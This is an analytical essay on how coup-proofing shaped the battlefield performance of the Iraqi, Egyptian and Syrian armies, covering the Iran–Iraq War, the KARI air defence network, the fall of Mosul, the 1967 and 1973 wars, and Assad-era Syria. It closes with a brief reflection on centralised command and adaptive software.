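Saddam then changed all four practices for the Guard. He gave its top post to an officer known for his record in battle, dismissed incompetent relatives, and searched the rest of the army for its best officers. He pulled Guard units from the front to retrain from squad level up, on firing ranges that ran day and night and on full-size copies of Iranian positions. He recalled many of the political officers, stopped rotating commanders, and let generals run operations he would once have directed from the palace. He also lifted restrictions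 on contact between the services. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to 25 or more by the end.

Most of the regular army got none of this, though five of its armoured and mechanised divisions received extra training. While Saddam was turning the Republican Guard into a field army, he created a Special Republican Guard, drawn mostly from the original Guard's members, to protect him in Baghdad. He also tightened his hold on the civilian parts of the state. The top of the Republican Guard remained overwhelmingly Sunni and Tikriti, and McMahon's argument suggests that promoting officers for loyalty in this way may have made it easier for Saddam to lift the other restrictions.

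### The offensives of 1988

Iraq attacked the Faw peninsula in April 1988. By most accounts, about 100,000 Iraqi troops, many of them from the Guard, retook it from some 15,000 defenders in about 35 hours. Four more quick offensives followed between May and July. Together they recovered nearly all the ground Iraq had lost in the previous five years, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire on essentially the terms it had refused in 1982. Iraq's losses were light compared with those in earlier battles, while Iran's army came close to collapse. Over the whole war, Iran lost 200,000 to 220,000 soldiers killed and Iraq at least 105,000.

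One alternative explanation for Iraq's success in 1988 is that it had more men. Its regular army grew from 200,000 men in 1980 to 805,000 in 1987. According to the Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War*, Saddam drafted only about 30,000 conscripts a year until 1985, out of an annual cohort of around 135,000, and roughly 70,000 a year after that. The Iraqis outnumbered the defenders at Faw by more than six to one, but they had also outnumbered the Iranians by up to six to one in places in 1980 and stalled within a week. The extra men made the 1988 offensives possible, but they do not explain why the attackers now used their advantage so quickly.

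Chemical weapons helped, but Iraq had been using gas since 1983, and in five years it had not broken the stalemate. Gas disables defenders for a limited time, so the attackers have to arrive while it still works, wearing protective clothing. Following an artillery barrage requires the same timing, and the Guard had just spent months rehearsing it.

Iranian exhaustion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Iran had suffered heavy losses in offensives every year since 1982, including a very bloody one near Basra in the winter of 1986–87, and was running short of volunteers. Iraqi missiles were hitting Tehran in the spring of 1988, and the US Navy badly damaged Iran's fleet the day after Faw fell. The Iraqi army might well have gained ground against such a weakened enemy even if it had kept its old habits. Comparing the Guard with ordinary Iraqi divisions doesn't settle the question, since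 the Guard had also received the best officers and much of the best equipment.

Iran's exhaustion probably explains much of the scale of its collapse, and the change of rules explains why Iraq could mount five prepared offensives in about three months. Pollack, who thinks culture mattered more than politics, points out that Iraqi generals tightly scripted the attacks and rehearsed them repeatedly. Talmadge accepts that the exercises were scripted. Rehearsal compensated for weak junior officers, as it had for Egypt in 1973, but it works only while the enemy behaves as planned. Still, the generals could not have rehearsed attacks of that size until Saddam allowed large exercises and let them talk to one another.

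IDA (2015), a US defence research institute, concluded from the Iran–Iraq War that initiative and professionalism mattered more on the battlefield than technology did. Iraq had better weapons from the first day, thanks to foreign suppliers and Arab loans, but for most of the war they did not bring it victory.

### Why the rules came back

Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes both the army's improvement and its later decline to the threats Saddam thought he faced. In 1980 he feared Kurdish rebels, Shia conspirators and his own officers more than he feared Iran. By 1986 he had concluded that Iran was the bigger danger to his rule, and he let part of the army prepare to fight it despite the risk of a coup. After the war ended, he no longer had a reason to take that risk.

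The danger from Iran had been obvious since 1982, so the account holds only if Saddam was slow to see it. The recordings support this, because they show generals still arguing with him about training in 1986 and 1987. It is less clear that he had stopped fearing his enemies at home, who tried to assassinate him again in 1987. The new Special Republican Guard may have mattered as much as any change in what he feared, because it protected the palace and so let him send the Republican Guard to the front.

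Saddam's actions after the war support Talmadge. He dismissed much of the Guard leadership that had won it for him, and one of his generals later complained that heroes who had survived the war lost their posts over one accusation or another.

Few outsiders noticed the Iraqi army's weaknesses. The Strategic Studies Institute, a US Army research body, said that Iraq had come out of the war with Iran as a superpower in the Persian Gulf. In September 1990, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US Army intelligence credited its army with the ability to run operations by several corps over 100 kilometres, though it noted the limits on commanders' initiative. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned from civilian and military analysts, concluded instead that rapid expansion after 1988 had probably diluted the army's quality and that political loyalty still took precedence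 over initiative.

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with a 100-hour ground offensive. Some Iraqi units surrendered at first contact, while others fought. On the second day, a platoon of Marine reservists in modern M1A1 tanks and an Iraqi tank battalion met unexpectedly at close range. The Marines destroyed thirty-four tanks in under ten minutes without losing any.

The Iraqi army could have lost that badly in 1991 without having got worse since 1988, because its enemy was so different. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that coalition technology and Iraqi failings multiplied each other's effects, and rejects explanations that rest on only one of them. American sights and guns were deadliest against crews who had dug their tanks in badly or posted no one to warn of an attack, and better-trained crews would have offered fewer such targets. On that view, Saddam's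 rules mattered more in 1991 than they had against Iran, because the coalition was better able than Iran to exploit Iraqi mistakes.

By 2003 Saddam had put his son Qusay in charge of the Guard and kept its regular divisions out of Baghdad for fear of a coup. When the Americans invaded that year, the army collapsed much faster than its size had led people to expect. But it had also been through twelve years of sanctions and bombing, so its collapse is weaker evidence about the effects of coup-proofing than the changes during the war with Iran.

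### KARI, a computer for a central commander

Saddam's air defences failed early in the war with Iran. Iranian aircraft flew over Iraqi cities almost freely, and Iraqi fighters made little effort to stop them because the defences could not tell friend from foe. In 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then spent heavily on a French-designed computer network called KARI, the French spelling of Iraq ("Irak") backwards.

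Iraq monitored its airspace with about 500 radars at some 100 sites, along with human observers. Their reports went to intercept operations centres, then to one of four sector operations centres, and then to the air defence operations centre in Baghdad. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the Baghdad centre made the crucial decisions. The collated picture then went back down to the missile batteries, gun units and airfields. The intercept centres guided fighters and missile batteries towards their targets. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, also describes this arrangement and calls it highly centralised.

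Iraq put the sector and intercept centres in hardened shelters and linked them by landline and microwave, with equipment that could switch between the two if a bomb cut a cable. This design protected the network against damage to its connections much more than against the loss of the people and computers at the top.

KARI's computers gathered radar tracks, combined them and sent them to the officers who needed them, work that clerks had previously done with telephones and plotting boards. The computers did not choose targets and fire by themselves, so KARI was mainly a decision-support system with weapons attached. Military censors removed parts of the survey's description before publication, and its account of how operators and computers shared the work is incomplete. The survey counts the roughly 8,000 anti-aircraft guns as part of the system, but *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during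 Operation DESERT STORM*, an article on the air-power history website From Balloons to Drones, reports that they worked independently. In practice the gunners fired barrages along bearings set in advance, so they had little need for a computer.

KARI suited a ruler like Saddam because it brought information straight to the capital and let a few trusted men direct the defence of the whole country. Of the four practices he had restricted, the network helped with information and made central command faster, but it did little for promotion or training.

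More than 80 per cent of the Iraqis whom France trained on its Mirage fighter failed the course, but the Iraqi air force qualified virtually all of them when they got home. Soviet instructors passed nearly everyone but judged fewer than half of those they passed fit for a Soviet front-line unit. Iraq assigned its best pilots to ground attack and left air combat to the rest. During the war with Iran, Iraqi pilots on bombing raids generally turned for home when an Iranian radar locked on to them.

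Coup-proofing does not explain all of this, although the survey treats the air force as sharing the army's political weaknesses. Iraq was short of money after 1988, its air force had always served mainly to support the army, and pilots were learning to fly more complicated aircraft than before. Saddam had also deliberately chosen caution. In 1981 he defended keeping his aircraft out of battle by arguing that they would still be there to bomb Iran two years later.

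### The night of 17 January 1991

The network had weak points that better operators could not have fixed. Its designers had expected attacks from Iran in the east and Israel in the west, so its coverage was poor in the south, facing Saudi Arabia. A gap between the western and central sectors ran from Saudi Arabia straight toward Baghdad. KARI could follow as many aircraft as a Middle Eastern air force was likely to send, which the Iraqis thought was plenty. France, whose engineers had designed the network, was now a member of the coalition preparing to attack it.

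Iraq's leaders did not expect to win in the air. They wanted their defences to shoot down enough aircraft to make the coalition start a ground war, in which Iraq hoped to inflict heavy casualties. They planned to use missiles against aircraft at medium and high altitude, and guns against any that flew low to escape the missiles.

At 02:38 on 17 January, American helicopters destroyed a group of radars near the middle of the Saudi–Iraqi border, as From Balloons to Drones recounts. Within minutes, F-117 stealth aircraft, which the remaining radars could barely detect, were bombing an intercept centre in the south-west and then air-defence and communications buildings in Baghdad. Cruise missiles hit the city's electricity supply. Decoy drones flew in to make radar crews think a large raid was coming, and when the crews switched on their radars, other aircraft fired missiles that homed on the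 signal. Many crews soon learned to leave their radars off, which protected the radars but left most of their missiles unguided.

KARI stopped working as a national system within hours, but parts of it kept working for longer. On 19 January Iraqi missiles shot down two F-16s from a large daylight raid on Baghdad, and the sector centre at Kirkuk, in the north, was out of action for only a few days of the war. The coalition declared air supremacy on 27 January. Around then Iraq began flying its surviving aircraft to Iran, more than a hundred in all, in keeping with Saddam's preference for saving them.

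The coalition lost about forty fixed-wing aircraft in combat over six weeks. Guns and short-range heat-seeking missiles caused most of these losses. Both were simple weapons that a soldier could fire, without a computer, at an aircraft he could see. The most centralised and automated part of Iraq's defences failed first. Coalition pilots avoided the guns and short-range missiles by flying higher, which was safe only because the radar-guided missiles were no longer a serious threat.

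### North Vietnam's air defence as a comparison

Biddle and Zirkle (1996), in *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World*, compare Iraq's air defence with that of North Vietnam in the 1960s and early 1970s. They link a country's ability to use complex technology to relations between its rulers and its soldiers. Air defence is a good test of this idea because it requires different services to share information quickly and operators to improvise when the enemy changes tactics, and rulers who fear coups discourage both.

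North Vietnam had Soviet missiles, radars and fighters, and linked them largely by radio, telephone and hand plotting. Its party leaders kept close control of the army but had little reason to fear a coup. Its missile crews learned to switch on their radars only at the last moment, and its controllers used small numbers of fighters to ambush American formations. In Korea and in the last years of the Second World War, American pilots had shot down more than ten enemy aircraft for each one they lost. Against North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, they shot down barely two. The US Navy then retrained its pilots, and its ratio rose to twelve to one in 1972. The US Air Force had not yet done the same, and its ratio that year was again only two to one.

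These figures support Biddle and Zirkle's argument, but they also show how much an air battle depends on the attacker's training. By 1991 American pilots had spent years in realistic exercises against mock air defences, and they had stealth aircraft and many more precision-guided bombs. In Vietnam, Washington had limited the targets, and the air force and the navy had run nearly separate campaigns. North Vietnam had years to learn from gradually increasing attacks, while Iraq's operators faced the full coalition attack on the first night.

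In the northern sector, the Kirkuk centre was working again after a few days, yet the American aircraft attacking from Turkey suffered no losses there, according to the U.S. Air Force survey. A working centre was evidently not enough to defend the sector. The aircraft that jammed and attacked Iraqi radars were probably part of the reason, as the survey allows, and the crews who received the centre's information may have been another.

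Any air defence that Iraq could have bought in 1990 would probably have lost to this coalition, even if relations between its officers and the president had been good. Better relations could have affected how many aircraft it shot down and how long it remained dangerous. Serbia's air defenders in 1999 had older missiles than Iraq's best, and they also failed to stop the bombing. But they moved their batteries and used their radars sparingly, shot down an F-117, and kept NATO pilots cautious for 78 days. Iraqi soldiers also adapted, hiding their mobile Scud launchers from the coalition throughout the war and keeping some communications open to the front.

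KARI's quick collapse is weaker evidence against automation than it seems. The system gave Saddam an accurate picture of the sky until the centres that assembled that picture were attacked. After that, the defence depended on local crews using their own judgement, which neither the computers nor his army had prepared them to do. A network that let batteries share tracks directly would have been harder to break, but it would also have let officers in different units talk to each other without going through Baghdad.

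### Mosul under an elected prime minister

Coup-proofing in Iraq continued after Saddam's fall. The United States disbanded his army in 2003 and built a new one for an elected government. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, was a Shia politician who had spent years in exile and suspected that former Ba'thists in the officer corps would try to take power. Given Iraq's history of coups, his fear was not unreasonable.

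Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki set up an office of the commander-in-chief that could give orders directly to units, bypassing the defence ministry. He also took control of the Counter Terrorism Service, the best-trained troops in the country. After the 2010 election he left the defence and interior ministries without permanent ministers. He appointed many senior commanders on an acting basis, which avoided a vote in parliament and meant they owed their jobs to him. Some posts went to men he trusted, and others were sold.

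In early June 2014 an estimated 800 to 1,500 fighters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group that already held territory in Syria and western Iraq, attacked Mosul, Iraq's second city. The government had tens of thousands of soldiers and police in and around the city on paper, but far fewer were there, because officers had been collecting the pay of men who stayed at home or did not exist. On the night of 9 June, senior commanders left, and when word spread their troops took off their uniforms and deserted. The city fell on 10 June, and within days the army that Maliki had coup-proofed lost several divisions' worth of men and equipment in northern Iraq.

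An Iraqi parliamentary inquiry in 2015 named Maliki among those responsible for the fall of Mosul, but coup-proofing is only part of the explanation. Many of the city's mostly Sunni residents resented a largely Shia army that had treated them harshly, so soldiers could expect little help from them. The army had also lost much of its logistics and intelligence support when American advisers left in 2011. Corruption had left units so short of soldiers that the army might have fled a determined attack under any prime minister. But Maliki's methods made the corruption worse, because commanders who had bought their posts or got them through loyalty were unlikely to be punished for missing soldiers.

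The Counter Terrorism Service did not collapse. American special forces had trained it for years, and its standards for selection and training were stricter than the regular army's. Iraqis who distrusted Maliki had called it his private militia. Its soldiers helped to hold the refinery at Baiji against the Islamic State that summer, and in 2016 and 2017 they led the fighting to retake Mosul, with very heavy losses.

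## Egypt in 1967 and 1973

Egypt fought Israel in the Sinai desert in June 1967 and again in October 1973. In 1967 its army there collapsed within four days. In 1973 it crossed the Suez Canal against a fortified line, defeated the first Israeli counterattacks and still held ground on the east bank when the war ended, although by then the Israelis had surrounded one of its two field armies. Egyptian culture can hardly have changed much in six years, and the enemy was the same. But the relationship between the president and his officers had changed, along with the army's weapons, its training and the aim of the war.

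The 1973 plan is also relevant to automation. Its planners expected little initiative from junior officers, so they gave each unit a fixed task and supplied guided missiles that let ordinary soldiers stop tanks and aircraft.

### A friend in charge of the army

Gamal Abdel Nasser came to power through an officers' coup in 1952 and had good reason to expect another. In 1953 he promoted his closest friend among the plotters, Abdel Hakim Amer, from major to major general and put him in command of the armed forces. Amer kept the officers loyal with promotions, housing, cars and protection for men who failed, but they became loyal to him rather than to Nasser. In 1962 Nasser tried to take away Amer's control over senior appointments, but he backed down after Amer resigned and Amer's followers in the army protested.

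Nasser depended on one officer, Amer, to protect him from the rest of the officer corps. In 1964 he had General Mohamed Fawzi, whom he trusted, made chief of staff. Amer then set up a separate command for the ground forces, which took over much of Fawzi's work. When the army moved into Sinai in May 1967, Amer added a front headquarters above the field army headquarters already there, and kept sending orders from Cairo himself. In *Reconstructing A Shattered Egyptian Army*, a review of Fawzi's memoirs, Manosevitz (2015) writes that the army turned inward while Amer pursued political power, and that the defeat began years before the retreat.

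The political scientist Risa Brooks has compared Egypt under Nasser with Egypt under his successor, Anwar Sadat. In *Shaping Strategy* (2008), she argues that relations between political and military leaders determine how well a state judges a war before fighting it. In her theory, the sharpness of their disagreements and the balance of power between them affect whether they share information and weigh military plans against diplomacy, whether the army assesses itself and its enemies honestly, and whether everyone knows who has the right to approve a plan. She expects the worst results when the two sides disagree and neither dominates, because each then withholds information and fights over who decides.

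Egypt in 1967 largely fits Brooks's theory. Nasser was competing with Amer for control of military policy, and the intelligence he received was politicised. He closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships in May and, by his own admission, went to war with little idea how badly his forces would do. Because the theory is about decisions at the top, it is better at explaining why Egypt provoked a war it was bound to lose than what happened to a particular battalion.

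On the morning of 5 June, Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground. According to an Egyptian editor close to Nasser, cited in Gawrych's US Army history *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Amer was flying to inspect the troops at the time. The senior field commanders had gathered at an airfield in central Sinai to meet him, so they were away from their units when the attack began.

Amer ordered a general withdrawal on the second day. Fawzi later wrote that Amer gave him about twenty minutes to plan it. He returned with a plan for a withdrawal over several days, in which some units would hold successive lines while others pulled back, but learned that Amer had already ordered everyone to leave in a single night. The withdrawal had almost none of the rearguards, timings and assigned roads that a retreat under attack needs. Some units received the order late or by rumour, and some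 commanders left before their men. Israeli tanks reached the Mitla Pass before many of the retreating columns, and aircraft destroyed the vehicles that piled up in front of it. Egypt lost 80 per cent of its ground equipment.

Amer was not to blame for all of this. An army in open desert without air cover would have been in serious trouble under any commander, and many Egyptian troops were away fighting in Yemen's civil war. But Egypt had also lost its air force on the ground in 1956, when it faced Britain and France as well as Israel, and Nasser had still saved part of his army in Sinai.

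After the defeat, Amer tried and failed to organise a coup against Nasser, according to *Reconstructing a Shattered Egyptian Army* (2015), another review of the memoirs. He died in custody that September, officially by suicide.

### What Sadat changed and what he kept

Much of the army's recovery took place before Sadat became president. Fawzi took command, and Nasser removed Amer's followers and made the chain of command run clearly to the president. Egypt drafted many more educated men, and the Soviet Union sent weapons and advisers. From 1969 to 1970 the army fought a war of attrition along the canal, which gave many officers combat experience. Better schooling and better weapons are therefore alternatives to any purely political explanation of the army's improvement.

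Sadat succeeded Nasser in 1970 and was no more willing to leave the army alone. In 1971 he jailed Fawzi along with other political rivals. His next war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, opposed a limited war. The army estimated that crossing the canal would cause 17,000 casualties, and the Soviets calculated losses as high as 35,000 over the first four days. Sadiq wanted to wait for a better-trained force of 250,000 that could win back Sinai in one campaign, and for an air force able to challenge Israel's. Sadat thought Egypt's economy and public could not wait the five to ten years this would take. In October 1972 he dismissed Sadiq after a stormy meeting. He also removed the deputy war minister, the commander of the navy and the commander of the Cairo military district, the post that matters most in a coup.

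Sadat replaced Sadiq with General Ahmad Ismail Ali, who was loyal and cautious. Nasser had sacked Ismail in 1969, so he owed his return to Sadat. As head of general intelligence, Ismail had himself judged the armed forces unready for war. The chief of staff, Saad al-Shazli, was one of the few senior officers who had been willing to risk a limited crossing. He and Ismail had disliked each other for years, which made them unlikely to plot together, whether or not Sadat had considered this.

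Sadat continued to promote for loyalty at the very top and to dismiss anyone who stood in his way. Unlike Nasser, he had no Amer to overrule him, so the army followed the plan he approved. He also let whole divisions train together, which many rulers who fear a coup forbid. The annual manoeuvres were so large and routine that Egypt could use them in 1973 to hide its preparations for the attack. Some information was still tightly restricted. Division commanders learned the date of the attack three days ahead, battalion commanders one day ahead, and platoon commanders six hours ahead. This kept the secret from Israel, and platoon commanders did not need to know sooner because they only had to repeat a rehearsed task.

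Sadat also asked less of his army. "Cross the canal and hold even ten centimeters of [the] Sinai," he told his generals in 1971, adding that he was exaggerating. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) likewise concluded that the Egyptians planned a limited offensive for its political effect. Sadat wanted to inflict casualties, break Israel's confidence that its army could deter any attack, and draw the United States into negotiations. Because the objective was limited, the army could concentrate its training on it.

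### A crossing by timetable

The Suez Canal was about 200 metres wide, and on the far side the Israelis had piled sand ramparts 20 to 25 metres high, so tanks could not land until engineers cut gaps. Each gap required moving 1,500 cubic metres of sand, which took sixty men with explosives and a bulldozer five or six uninterrupted hours. A young officer suggested washing the sand away instead, and tests showed that five pumps could open a gap in two to three hours. Israeli planners had expected the Egyptians to need at least a day, and perhaps two, to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead.

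Egypt's plan for the 1973 canal crossing gave each of seventy engineer groups one gap to open in the Israeli sand rampart. The infantry would cross in twelve waves, fifteen minutes apart, and 32,000 men were to be three to four kilometres inland by dusk. Every unit, bridge and headquarters had a fixed destination and arrival time, and the engineers had built about 2,000 kilometres of roads and tracks to get them there. The troops rehearsed the plan repeatedly.

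In 1973, five Egyptian divisions attacked side by side with no main effort. The Israelis lost hours looking for the main effort they had been trained to expect. The arrangement also suited an army with slow, centralised command, because nobody had to decide during the battle which division was succeeding and should get the reserves.

The attack began at 2:05 p.m. on 6 October. By the next morning Egypt had about 50,000 men and 400 tanks across the canal, and 280 of its men had been killed. In the southern sector the clay resisted the water jets, and the engineers needed more than sixteen hours to finish their bridges and ferries, compared with nine in the north. The general in charge of engineers went to the site to help, and a brigadier died while directing the building of a bridge. So Egyptian officers could improvise, at least when the aim was clear and the problem was technical.

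Pollack, who puts most of the blame for Arab defeats on culture, accepts that the Egyptian army did well in set pieces like the 1973 canal crossing. A review of his work in Manara Magazine, *Book Review* (2024), adds that Arab armies have, if anything, done better than one might expect at engineering and logistics. *Egyptian Security Concerns* (2012), a study released by the US Defense Department, concludes that the war taught the Egyptian army the value of narrowly planned, rehearsed attacks. Rehearsal cannot supply initiative, however. In an example from the Manara review, a Syrian armoured column broke through on the Golan Heights in 1973 and then stopped for the night, as ordered, ten minutes from the bridge it was supposed to take. Brooks (2003), in *Making Military Might*, criticised the concepts and method of Pollack's earlier book on Arab armies. Egypt's record gives some support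 to her doubts, since the same culture produced both the rout of 1967 and the crossing.

### Missiles in place of skill

Once across the Suez Canal, the infantry had to survive without tanks for about ten hours. In 1967 Israeli tank crews had moved and shot much better than Egyptian ones. In 1973 Israeli pilots flew about 200 hours a year, compared with 70 for Egyptian pilots. Six years of training was unlikely to close those gaps, so the Egyptians looked for ways to fight in which the gaps would not matter.

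Egyptian infantry used the Sagger, a portable Soviet missile, against tanks. The gunner lay hidden and steered it with a small joystick, which sent signals down a wire that unreeled behind the missile. Gawrych puts its effective range at about a mile, while HistoryNet describes it as deadly at up to nearly two miles. Other soldiers carried the RPG-7, a rocket launcher for close range. The Sagger still required skill. A gunner had to keep the missile on course for twenty seconds or more while the tank might be firing at him, and Egypt drilled its gunners on simulators. But this was a single skill that one man could learn in a fixed place, whereas a tank platoon has to find the enemy, judge distances, fire and change position together. The Sagger was in effect an early remote-controlled weapon, and it worked for an army that could not match its enemy in manoeuvre.

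Egypt defended against aircraft with a belt of Soviet missile batteries and radar-directed guns along the canal, which allowed its air force to stay out of fights it would have lost. Israeli pilots had expected to spend the first two days destroying this belt. Because of the surprise attack, they had to fly into it to support their ground troops. Israel lost thirty aircraft in the first twenty-seven hours across the Egyptian and Syrian fronts.

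Israel's ground attacks on 8 October also failed. One battalion attacked towards the canal near Firdan with about twenty-five tanks, hardly any infantry and little artillery or air support. Within minutes it lost eighteen tanks to missiles, tanks and guns. That afternoon another battalion of about the same size attacked the same Egyptian division and also lost eighteen. The Egyptian commander had warning of the second attack and had prepared the ground for it.

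Israeli mistakes made the Egyptian infantry's success in 1973 easier. The CIA study blames Israeli overconfidence, and *Crossing under Fire* describes how the attack shattered Israel's faith in fast-moving armour and aircraft. The Israelis had neglected infantry and artillery since 1967, so their tanks had little protection against hidden infantry with missiles. Only 460 reservists held the strongpoints on the canal, and on 8 October the Israeli commander in the south changed his plan overnight and sent away a division that should have been in support. Against an army that combined tanks, infantry and artillery properly, the Egyptian infantry would probably have lost more men and more ground.

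The technology also limited the plan. The larger anti-aircraft missiles took about nine hours to move, and from the west bank they covered only about twenty kilometres of Sinai. The planners therefore stopped the advance at twelve to fifteen kilometres, well short of the mountain passes at fifty or more, which most senior officers wanted to reach. Egyptian troops who went beyond the missiles' cover usually fared badly. Helicopters flew some 1,700 commandos deep into Sinai, and by one Israeli estimate the Israelis shot down twenty helicopters and killed, wounded or captured 1,100 of the men. Some of these raids delayed the Israeli reserves. One company held up an armoured brigade for hours on the northern road, but seventy-five of its men were killed.

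### The attack of 14 October

By 9 October the plan had largely succeeded, but there was no firm agreement on what to do next. A group of senior officers urged Ismail to go for the passes at once, before the Israelis recovered. He refused, and so did Shazli, who thought it suicidal to leave the cover of the missiles. The officers' argument had some merit, since Israel had only about 400 tanks left in Sinai that night and was putting its main effort into the Syrian front. But the Egyptians would have had to fight a moving battle without air cover, against crews who were better at it, and the outcome is impossible to know.

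Three days later Sadat settled the matter by ordering an attack towards the passes, mainly to draw Israeli forces away from Syria, which was losing on the Golan Heights and had asked for help. Shazli and the commanders of both field armies objected, and Ismail obtained a delay of one day.

On the morning of 14 October, four armoured brigades and one mechanised infantry brigade advanced along four routes over open ground with the sun in their eyes. The five infantry divisions stayed in their bridgeheads. Israeli tanks were waiting in prepared positions, and some Israeli troops had new American TOW anti-tank missiles. The Egyptians were retreating by early afternoon and left behind about 250 destroyed tanks, more than they had lost in the previous eight days. One armoured brigade lost 60 of its 124 tanks in under eight hours. The 21st Armoured Division, which had begun the war with about 280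 tanks, ended the day with 136.

Most armies would have lost heavily in the attack that Sadat ordered. The Israelis had made much the same mistake six days earlier, when they sent tanks forward without enough support against men with missiles in good positions. The Egyptian losses therefore do not prove that Egyptian officers were helpless without a script. They are better evidence of how completely Egypt's earlier success had depended on fighting from prepared ground under the missile belt, an advantage that the same men with the same equipment lost when they drove a few kilometres east.

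The 1973 war is also a test of Brooks's theory. She counts Sadat's ability to overrule his generals as a strength, and without it there would have been no crossing of the Suez Canal that October. The same ability let him order the attack of 14 October against the advice of the officers who understood it best. Her theory allows for this, since she expects a dominant leader who disagrees sharply with his generals to get clear decisions but less thorough debate.

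### Thirty tanks on the west bank

The attack also used up armour that Egypt had held in reserve west of the canal. On the night of 15 October, an Israeli division commanded by Ariel Sharon reached the canal at Deversoir, near the boundary between the two Egyptian armies. About 600 paratroopers and then some 30 tanks crossed to the west bank on boats and rafts.

The first Israeli troops to cross the Suez Canal were very exposed. Egyptian infantry on the east bank still held the roads that the Israelis needed for their bridging equipment, and one Israeli brigade lost 56 of its 97 tanks there in twelve hours of close fighting. No more Israeli tanks got across for thirty-seven hours after late morning on 16 October 1973. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, suggested abandoning the operation.

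The Egyptian Second Army's headquarters learned of the crossing at half past one that morning but took no decisive action. Its staff underestimated the crossing force and sent units that were too small, one after another. When the high command in Cairo took over, it made the same mistake. On 17 October the Egyptians attacked the crossing site from north and south at once, but the two forces did not coordinate, and an ambush destroyed most of the tanks coming from the south. Gawrych blames an overly centralised command that reacted too slowly for a war of movement.

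From 18 October the Israelis crossed the Suez Canal in large numbers. Their ground troops overran missile sites west of the canal, which opened a corridor for their aircraft. Egyptian jets fought to close it and lost. The missile belt had defeated air attack but had no good defence against tanks in its rear. It failed because the enemy attacked it in a way its builders had not prepared for, and KARI, Iraq's air defence network, later failed for much the same reason.

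Shazli returned from the front on 20 October and asked to bring four armoured brigades back from the east bank within a day, before the Israelis could trap them. Ismail refused. Sadat came to the command centre that night, listened to his generals and ruled that not one soldier would withdraw. He needed the ground for negotiations, and he and Ismail remembered how an order to pull back had turned into a rout in 1967. By the ceasefire the Israelis had cut off 30,000 to 40,000 men of the Third Army.

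Those men kept their units together while surrounded, to the surprise of senior officers in Cairo. Soldiers, militia and townspeople drove an Israeli division out of Suez City, killing 80 of its soldiers, and commandos and paratroopers stopped Sharon short of Ismailia. Nobody had rehearsed any of this, so at least some small Egyptian units could defend a place on their own initiative. The failures came in attacks that needed several brigades to work together at short notice, the kind of operation that slow orders from the capital harm most.

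### Whether adaptive software would have done better

Planning the crossing was much like programming a machine. The planners decided what each unit would do and when, tested the sequence until it ran smoothly, and chose weapons that needed only narrow skills. This let a fairly ordinary army beat a better one, as long as its troops stayed under the cover of their missiles and the Israelis kept attacking with tanks alone. Machines that follow fixed instructions would probably also be effective only in the conditions their designers had prepared for. Unlike the trapped soldiers of the Third Army, they would be unable to keep fighting sensibly after the plan had run out.

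Software that adapts might escape the limit. To respond to the Israeli crossing, it would have had to recognize that thirty tanks on the west bank were the start of a major operation, then produce a new plan for units from two armies by the next morning. The first task would have been easier, because it mostly meant combining reports faster than the Second Army's staff did. A system trained on many simulated battles may do well in new ones that resemble them, but an enemy looks for situations that its designers left out. A ruler might find out only in a war how well the system's training carries over.

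Adapting would also have required Sadat's permission. On 20 October Shazli knew what he wanted to do with the four brigades, but Sadat stopped him for political reasons that sensors would not have detected. A command system could have produced the same plan sooner, and Sadat could still have refused it. To gain from the system's speed, he would have had to let it move brigades without asking him, and he had dismissed a war minister for much less than that.

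## Syria under the Assads, 1970 to 2024

Syria, Egypt's partner in the 1973 war, had a worse history of coups than Egypt. Officers staged three in 1949 alone, and later coups brought the Baath Party to power in 1963 and Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer, in 1970. Hafez ruled until his death in 2000, and his son Bashar ruled until 8 December 2024, when armed opposition forces entered Damascus eleven days after beginning their offensive. The family's methods prevented any successful coup for fifty-four years, but they did not produce an army that would fight for the family when its rule was threatened.

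### A minority in command

The Assads are Alawites, a religious minority of about a tenth of Syria's population, while 70 to 75 per cent of Syrians are Sunni Muslims. A conscript army was bound to be mostly Sunni, so Hafez put Alawites in the posts that mattered most in a coup. *Alawi Control of the Syrian Military Key to Regime's Survival*, an analysis of the army at the start of the 2011 uprising, rates only two of its eleven divisions, the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division, as firmly reliable. About 15,000 special forces soldiers were also dependable. Most of the ordinary soldiers in these units were Alawites too, and only the Republican Guard could deploy inside Damascus. Sunni officers could rise high, and Mustafa Tlass was defence minister for over thirty years, but they rarely had direct command of many troops.

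Several intelligence services watched the army and each other. Each unit had a security officer who answered to an intelligence headquarters instead of the unit's commander. Hafez balanced the sects against each other to some extent, but Bashar largely gave this up after 2011. Al-Mustafa (2020) found in *Power Centers in the Syrian Army 2020* that Alawites held all forty of the most powerful army posts in March 2020, and that officers from Latakia province alone held 58 per cent of them.

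The political scientist Hicham Bou Nassif studied what this did to Sunni officers. In the summer of 2014 he interviewed officers who had defected to Turkey, and with their help compiled the sectarian background of 81 men who had held the most senior commands under Bashar. His interviewees described academy classes in which Alawites took most of the places. They also resented Alawite generals who built villas in their home villages on official salaries of no more than $800 a month, while other units made do with defective equipment. As defectors, they were probably angrier than the many Sunni officers who stayed. But the list of commanders supports their main complaint, that the best posts were closed to them whatever they did.

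### Rifaat al-Assad and the Defence Companies

In 1971 Hafez put his younger brother Rifaat in charge of the Defence Companies, which Syria Direct's *Rifaat al-Assad* likens to a praetorian guard. They were a classic parallel force with their own tanks. They are often said to have had more than 55,000 men by 1984, but that figure is unconfirmed.

Hafez had a severe heart attack in November 1983, and Rifaat began behaving as his successor. He looked for support among the generals, some of whom wavered. By February 1984 his troops had taken up positions around Damascus. Al Majalla's *Rifaat Assad's death in exile is justice denied* lists the men who organised against him, including the defence minister, the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence. They had to work in secret because Rifaat's troops, who were supposed to protect the president, now controlled the main roads into Damascus.

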